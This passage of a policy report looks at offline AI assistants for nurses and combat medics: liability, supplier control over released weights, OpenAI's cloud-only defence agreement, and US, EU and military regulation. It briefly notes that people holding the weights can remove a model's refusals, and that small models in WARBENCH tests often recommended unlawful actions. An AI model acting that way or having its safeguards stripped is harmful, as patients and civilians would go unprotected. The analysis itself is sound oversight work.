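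| The medic misread a correct answer | The answer | The medic |

Without the log, investigators know only that the medic gave the drug, so the medic is the easiest person to blame. Many designers, including Dantas and colleagues, encourage this by stating that the final decision stays with the user. That is a sensible way to keep people thinking, but it is fair only if the user could check the assistant's advice. A commander who issues the assistant without a second source, or who leaves one medic with six casualties, should share the responsibility.

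Refusing to use the assistant may not protect the medic either. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for disregarding a correct one. In a September 2026 article that Sánchez cites, Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims with AI as a possible factor. A missing log would make such a claim much harder to settle. Users therefore have their own reason to want a second copy of the log, which may be their only proof that they followed the guidance they were given.

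### What a developer gives up with the weights

A cloud provider can filter questions and answers, review how customers use the model and suspend their accounts. These controls depend on requests passing through the provider's servers, so they do not work when the model runs on somebody else's machine. People who have the weights can also alter the model's built-in refusals.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that, after releasing the models, OpenAI can't add protections to copies that others hold or revoke their access. It also acknowledges that organisations deploying the models may have to rebuild the safeguards that OpenAI's own services provide. EdgeRunner 20B is built on a model from this family.

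OpenAI therefore had to do more of its checking in advance. It trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking, and concluded that they stayed below its "High" risk threshold. This test covers large-scale misuse, but not whether the model gives a medic the right dose. OpenAI states in the model card that the models "are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease". EdgeRunner AI nevertheless built an assistant for combat medics on one of them. Further training and testing may justify this use, but OpenAI has no technical means of preventing it.

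When a model runs without a cloud connection, the organisation using it can restore the lost controls locally. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own server can filter answers, give each nurse an account and review the logs. These controls are much harder to apply on a single phone or laptop.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI has taken the opposite approach in its contract for classified military work. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and updated on 2 March, describes a "cloud-only deployment". OpenAI says it is keeping its models off edge devices because somebody might use them there to run autonomous lethal weapons.

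The agreement bars the department from using the technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says it can verify compliance because it runs and updates its own classifiers, programs that screen how people use the models. OpenAI staff with security clearances also stay involved, and the company could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

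There is a good argument for this, because a supplier that runs the model can notice a forbidden use and respond the same day, while a supplier whose model is on a disconnected laptop has to trust the customer. But OpenAI goes too far in claiming that a cloud deployment cannot power fully autonomous weapons because these would need a model at the edge. A weapon that has to keep working under jamming would need one, but a weapon with a working link could in principle take instructions from a remote model. The filters and the contract are therefore still needed to help prevent this use. Outsiders can read the clauses that OpenAI quotes but can't observe the filters in operation.

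The cloud-only policy also doesn't cover OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which the company had released more than six months earlier. According to *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice about a WIRED article from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the models drew significant interest from the US military and its contractors for secure offline use. OpenAI therefore controls the models it supplies under the contract but not the open-weight ones that a unit can carry into the field. This policy can be consistent if the open models are much less dangerous, but "cloud-only" describes one agreement, not all military use of OpenAI's technology.

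### The case for a tool that nobody can switch off

A commander may see the supplier's control as another way to lose the assistant, besides an enemy jamming the link. The supplier can end the contract, change its policy or update a filter so that it blocks a legitimate question during an operation.

Disputes with suppliers happen. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Anthropic, which had worked with the US government since 2024, refused to change its position on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said it would fight any "supply chain risk" designation in court, and OpenAI also opposed that designation. Whichever side was right, a unit that depended on one supplier's cloud model would have had good reason to worry.

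Tyler Saltsman, chief executive of EdgeRunner AI, which sells local models, told Blaze News that people who use cloud models lose their AI when they lose the network, while his customers keep "uninterrupted access" and send no data to the cloud. He is right about losing access, but that is a reason to use any local model, not his in particular. He has also said that the large AI companies keep their products online because "they want to spy on you". The article gives no evidence for that motive, and Saltsman has a commercial interest in the claim.

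A tool that nobody can switch off remotely also keeps running when it is wrong or in enemy hands. The supplier's ability to shut a tool down matters more for one that helps plan attacks than for a medic's treatment guide. Shutting down the guide remotely could cause deaths if a medic needed it at that moment, and expiry dates and recall notices can deal with many wrong doses. In the WARBENCH tests, small models for local devices often recommended unlawful actions in difficult scenarios, and nobody outside the unit would see such a recommendation from an offline tool.

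An armed force that rejects control by suppliers could assign oversight of the assistant to its own office, separate from the units that use it. The office would test the filters, keep copies of the logs and have the power to withdraw a tool. It could work well against mistakes, which the force itself wants to find, but it would be weaker against misuse ordered from above, because it would answer to the same leadership. OpenAI's arrangement is meant to guard against such misuse.

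## Which rules and standards apply

Hospitals and armed forces that oversee their own assistants must also follow outside rules. Most depend on what the software is for, not on whether it has a connection, so a developer can meet many of them offline. The hardest to meet are the duties to keep advice current and to learn about faults after release.

American and European rules don't cover MAM-AI on the nurse-midwife's phone in Zanzibar, which has its own medicines agency. They would apply if the developer offered MAM-AI in those markets, and they are still a useful standard for judging it. PATH warns that generative AI has advanced faster than the evidence and governance it needs in poorer countries.

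### When US law treats an assistant as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
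3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The guidance isn't binding, but the criteria are law. Critics had argued that the 2022 version added conditions that weren't in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January.

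None of the criteria involves a network connection. A phone assistant that answers a licensed nurse's typed questions could meet the first and third. The second is harder for a language model to meet, because the FDA expects information from well-understood and accepted sources. A World Health Organization guideline qualifies, but an answer generated from the model's training has no source to inspect. MAM-AI's citations help meet this criterion only for the parts of an answer that come from the cited pages.

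Urgency is the main obstacle. In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the user probably lacks time to review the advice. The agency also argues that urgency increases automation bias, but the tissue-sample experiment described earlier only partly supports that claim.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March town hall, gives some idea of which software counts as a medical device. Officials said that software predicting a heart problem within 24 hours would count, but that not every warning about harm within 24 hours would. They also said that use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device, and that a language model can avoid being classed as one if it lets the professional review its reasoning properly.

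The 2026 revision also introduced an exception for software that gives a single recommendation. Such software normally fails the third criterion, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Urgency used to count under the third criterion and now counts only under the fourth, so urgent software can't use the exception.

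| Use of an assistant | Likely status in the US | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks a routine antenatal question and gets options from a cited guideline | Possibly not a device | She has time to check |
| The same nurse asks about a woman who is bleeding heavily | Device | The decision is urgent |
| A pregnant woman asks about her own symptoms | Device | She is not a health professional |
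| A radiologist gets one suggested diagnosis from written findings | Enforcement unlikely if only one is appropriate | The software reads text, not the scan |
| A ward server looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen readings | Device | Repeated readings form a pattern |
| A combat medic asks how to stop heavy bleeding | Device | The decision is urgent |

These are interpretations of the published criteria, not FDA decisions about particular products. The same app could fit both of the first two rows within a few minutes. A product can combine device and non-device functions, but they are hard to separate when users type every question into one box. MAM-AI's instructions forbid the model to decline any clinical question, so its developer could hardly claim that the product is only for routine use.

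US device law has no blanket exemption for the armed forces, so an assistant for combat medics can raise the same regulatory questions as one for nurses. A 2017 law does let the defence department ask the FDA to speed up reviews of products that troops need.

In one footnote to the guidance, the FDA does assume a connection. It asks developers to keep drug information up to date and give users a way to get the latest version. Its example is a direct link to a trusted website, which doesn't work on a disconnected phone. The developer could instead show the date of the stored advice and a pharmacist's telephone number. The FDA accepts alternative approaches to its recommendations, but it hasn't said whether this one would be enough.

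### Agreeing on changes in advance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a maker can get some changes approved in advance by submitting a plan with its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the covered changes without applying again. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

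A plan has three parts. For an offline maternal-health assistant, it might look like this invented example.

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | A new guideline pack each month for all phones, with no change to the model |
| Method for making and testing them | Two clinicians review the changed passages, and the developer reruns the test questions on each supported phone |
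| Assessment of their impact | Some phones will keep the old pack for weeks, and new passages may make unrelated answers worse |

Such a plan is more valuable offline than online. If a correction takes a week to reach the phones, a regulatory review before release would keep the wrong dose in use even longer. Adding documents is also easier to plan for than replacing the model.

The delay complicates the plan too. Mondaq's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers the December 2024 version of the guidance, explains that the maker must state how often it expects to make changes and whether each change applies to all devices equally or varies between sites. A monthly pack is meant for every phone, but the phones will install it on different dates, so the plan should limit how many versions can be in use at once. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control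 Plan Guidance*, which covers the same version, adds that makers must describe how they will tell users about changes. For a disconnected phone, the simplest way is to put the notice in the pack and show it after installation.

### What the FDA may ask for next

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices is still a draft. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page document that covers a product's whole life. In it, the FDA asks for evidence of performance, a risk management plan and clear labelling of limitations (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The agency has placed the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, which ranks below the A-list. In October 2026, AI guidance was again among the agency's priorities for the coming fiscal year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize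 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

The FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and invited comments until 19 October. The paper sets no requirements, but it suggests judging risk by how much the device does on its own and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It also suggests that makers first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm that it works in clinical conditions.

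Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists ways to get that confirmation without a full trial, including tests on past patient data, tests with standardised patients and "shadow" use, in which the device runs without affecting care. A developer could do all of these on a disconnected phone.

Another of the FDA's ideas would suit offline assistants less well. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. A cloud provider could monitor its product daily, while the maker of an offline phone app might wait two weeks for its first logs. If the FDA adopts this approach, it should ask for stronger evidence before release when monitoring will be slow.

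The FDA may also want device makers to monitor the underlying model that another company supplies, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). An offline assistant has an advantage here because its downloaded weights stay the same until somebody replaces them, whereas a cloud supplier can change its model without the maker's involvement.

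### European medical device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a patient. This would normally include an app that recommends treatment for a particular patient, whether or not it works offline, but not a searchable library of guidelines.

Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. If a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm, the software can be in class III, the highest. An independent body must assess devices in class IIa or above before sale. The European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including Rule 11, in December 2025, so a developer should check which text is in force.

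After release, the maker must actively collect information on the device's performance. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously worsened. If the device is an offline phone, the maker could learn of an incident weeks late. The deadline would start only then, but the duty to collect information means that the maker can't simply wait for complaints. Aletheia's developers, who receive no reports from their laptops, would need another method in Europe, such as regular calls or visits to clinics.

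### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include medical devices that need an independent assessment, so a treatment assistant in class IIa or above would qualify. The Act separately lists systems that triage patients in emergencies as high-risk.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements in 2026. As Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set out, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

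| Duty | What the Act requires | What it means offline |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The system records relevant events automatically throughout its life | The log can stay on the device |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | The overseer may be one nurse working alone |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The system performs consistently and withstands errors and attacks | The developer must test local failures, such as an interrupted update |
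| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life | Users can supply the data later, for example on a memory stick |

None of these articles requires a live connection. They also set no limit on the delay in collecting data from the field or on the age of stored medical advice. A provider could upload logs every day or every three months and claim to comply either way, so regulators would have to judge whether the delay suits the risk.

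Other articles require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. This may conflict with local privacy rules. Nowak and colleagues report that the data protection officer at Bonn limited chat storage to 30 days. The works council, which represents employees, agreed to the system only if the hospital didn't collect usage statistics to monitor staff. Both conditions protect people, but they would make a fault that develops slowly harder to trace. A hospital could keep a separate log without names or full conversations, though reviewers would then be less able to judge individual answers.

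The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, covers many digital products that aren't medical devices. It requires makers to provide security updates, automatically where applicable. It doesn't cover products made exclusively for defence.

### When a hospital becomes the maker

Whether a hospital that downloads an open-weight model becomes a device manufacturer depends on the purpose it gives the model. Correcting grammar is not a medical purpose, but a hospital that sets the model up to recommend treatment has probably made a medical device, even though another company trained the model and intended it for general use.

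| What the hospital does | Likely position under EU device law |
|---|---|
| Offers a general model for language correction | Not a medical device |
| Builds a treatment assistant for its own patients | A device made in-house, with reduced duties |
| Supplies that assistant to another hospital's legal entity | Full manufacturer's duties |
| Buys an approved assistant and changes its medical purpose | Takes on the manufacturer's duties |
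| Buys an approved assistant and replaces its model | Takes on those duties if the change could affect compliance |

A hospital that takes the in-house route must meet the regulation's safety requirements, run a quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its use. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Saving a licence fee would be a weak justification. A need to keep records on an isolated network might be a stronger one, but only if no approved product can run there.

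The AI Act also distinguishes between a "deployer", which uses a system, and a "provider", which carries most of the duties. An organisation can be a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service for its own use, and it becomes one if it gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. Bonn's compliance department classed the hospital as a deployer. The hospital had defined the assistant's purpose as text support without autonomous clinical decisions, so another hospital that used the same model for treatment recommendations couldn't safely assume the same classification. It is less clear whether an in-house device counts as high-risk, because such devices don't normally need an independent assessment. A hospital would need legal advice on this point.

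A hospital that fine-tunes a general-purpose model rarely becomes responsible for the model itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a threshold of about one third of the computing power used in the original training. Training a small adapter on the hospital's own records would take far less than that, but the hospital would still be responsible for the assistant it built.

### Two standards for medical software

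ISO 14971 sets out a process for managing the risks of medical devices. The maker identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risk, and keeps checking after release. The standard doesn't set an acceptable rate of dangerous answers. For an offline assistant, the risk estimate has to include how long a faulty version would stay in use.

The standard also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Makers should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last. Leaving doses out of the assistant removes one hazard by design. Blocking an expired dose is a protective measure, and displaying "check this dose" is a warning. The maker also has to assess any new risk that a measure creates, such as leaving nurses with no other source for a dose.

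IEC 62304 covers how makers develop and maintain medical software. Its amended 2006 edition sorts software into classes A to C by the harm a failure could cause, and requires more rigorous work in the higher classes. It also requires makers to control versions, which helps them manage the mix of old and new components that can build up on offline phones.

Open-weight models do not fit the standard well. When a product includes software that somebody else developed, the product's maker must define what that software needs to do and, in the higher classes, check the published lists of its known faults. An ordinary software library may have such a list, but nobody can list every question that a language model answers wrongly, so the maker has to rely more on its own tests.

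### Rules for military assistants

The AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it doesn't cover a planning assistant built only for an army, however risky the assistant may be. If the company also sells the assistant to civilian ambulance services, the exclusion doesn't cover that use. The Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent general exclusion, so a European army's medical assistant may still have to meet device rules.

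The British Ministry of Defence has its own AI policy, *JSP 936*, whose mandatory part dates from November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, so it applies to a medic's assistant as well as to a weapon. Each defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks and show that a system is reliable for its intended use. If a unit expects to lose its connection, that would include showing that the system is reliable offline. *JSP 936* lets the team decide how long an outage to test and how many errors are acceptable.

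The 2024 US manual DoDM 5000.101 covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems in major programmes. It calls for tests in realistic conditions with the people who will use the system. A realistic test of a laptop meant for use where signals are jammed would have to include jamming. A small pilot that a unit buys for itself may receive less scrutiny than a major programme.

The US Department of War also wants to move quickly. Its January 2026 AI strategy set a goal of being able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. That would help a unit whose assistant runs on an old model, but it leaves little time for testing. In the earlier example, grading enough answers to rule out a dangerous rate of 1 in 10,000 would take a clinician 1,500 hours. Ten graders working eight hours a day would need 19 working days for the grading alone, and would have to start again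 with the next model.

### Weapons that lose their connection

The best-known US rule about AI and lost communications is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the department still cites the 2023 edition.

The directive governs weapons, not assistants that only give advice. Besides human judgement over the use of force, it requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions. If communications with an uncrewed platform, such as an armed drone, fail or degrade, its semi-autonomous weapons must not select and engage targets that an authorised person hasn't already selected.

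If an operator tells a drone to attack a particular radar and jamming then cuts the link, under this rule the drone may continue towards that radar but may not choose a second one by itself. The rule doesn't apply to a laptop that answers a medic's question about burns, because the laptop doesn't choose or attack targets.

The division is less clear for an assistant that helps identify targets. Suppose an offline assistant mislabels a civilian telephone mast in a photograph as an enemy radar. An analyst adds it to a target list, and a missile later strikes it. The directive covers the missile, which worked perfectly, but the weapon's review may never examine the assistant that made the error.

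Losing the connection makes such a mistake more likely if the assistant switches to a weaker model or the analyst can't ask anyone else. A person still selects the target, so the lost-communications rule doesn't protect against bad advice. But the law of war still applies, including the duty to take feasible steps to verify a target. The Brazilian assistant in the earlier pilot got two of ten identification questions wrong, which shows why a commander shouldn't treat its answer as verification.

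The department's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find or prioritise targets for an operator. An assistant built into a weapon for that purpose could therefore come under the directive as part of the weapon. A separate laptop running the same model might not, even if an analyst copies its output across by hand. It would be sensible to test both the same way, because an error could affect targeting in either case. Extending weapon reviews to every military assistant would go too far, since it would delay low-risk tools for supplies and training.

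### Is there a standard for disconnected AI?

None of the laws, policies and standards above was written specifically for disconnected AI. A specialised standard may exist elsewhere, but the closest documents cover only parts of the problem. The five connectivity regimes, for example, are only a proposed way to describe disconnection.

The best technical guidance is on updates. Besides The Update Framework, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point to an internet standard for updating the built-in software of small connected devices. Like the signed packs described earlier, it uses sequence numbers and allows an expiry date. It doesn't help with choosing that date, because the choice depends on what could happen to a patient given an outdated dose.

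General AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, help an organisation assign responsibilities and document risks. They also apply offline, but they don't set numerical limits for an assistant that connects once a month.

### A safety case for the midwife's phone

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British defence projects have long used them. The one below is for MAM-AI on a phone with 6 GB of memory. Its overall claim is that nurse-midwives in Zanzibar can use the app without putting patients at greater risk than if the midwives used printed guidelines alone.

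| Claim | Evidence so far | Evidence still needed | Help from existing standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app's purpose and limits are clear | Instructions for clinical users | A decision on whether it is for emergencies | Good: device law and ISO 14971 |
| Dangerous answers are rare enough | No confirmed dangerous answer in 312 cases, but about 16% rated potentially harmful | Clinicians' ratings of answers to local questions | Partial: a process, but no acceptable rate |
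| Nurses' phones perform like the tested system | Similar results on one tablet and a server | Tests on the cheaper phones nurses own | Partial: version control in IEC 62304 |
| A nurse working alone can spot and reject bad advice | Links to source pages | Simulated night shifts with planted errors | Weak: a duty, but no agreed test |
| Withdrawn advice goes out of use quickly enough | Installation by download, cable or memory card | Signed packs, expiry dates and a tested recall | Weak: update methods, but no maximum age |
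| The developer learns of serious faults quickly enough | None from the field | A trial of delayed logs and complaints | Weak: a duty to monitor, but no maximum delay |
| Care stays safe if the phone fails | None from the field | Practice with the phone switched off and a dose card | Partial: ISO 14971 covers the risk but prescribes no drill |

Even in the United States, there is no accepted method for testing whether a nurse working alone can review the app's advice independently. An official at the FDA town hall was asked what usability testing would show that professionals can do this, and said the agency had no specific recommendations, although it may ask for such tests. The developer could measure how many planted dosing errors nurses catch when using the app, and compare the care they give with the care given by nurses using the printed guideline.

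The developer and the health ministry could set the missing time limits themselves, starting from how many bad answers they would tolerate:

maximum age in days = tolerated answers with the old dose / questions about that dose per day.

In the earlier clinic example, staff asked about the withdrawn dose once a day. If the ministry would tolerate no more than five answers with the old dose, the limit is five days. A clinic that connects once a month can't meet that limit through ordinary updates, so the ministry would need to send a recall by text message or telephone. If the old dose could kill, the ministry might tolerate no such answers, so the dose should come from a checked card that staff can replace by hand.

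The same reasoning sets a time limit for finding and correcting a fault. If 200 phones together give two seriously faulty answers a day and the ministry would tolerate 20 in total, the fault must be corrected within ten days of the first faulty answer. In the earlier example, this took about 12 days when phones uploaded full logs every two weeks, so they would have to connect more often.

On the present evidence, the safety case doesn't support giving the app to nurses who work alone. It could support a supervised study in which an experienced midwife checks every dose before anyone gives it.
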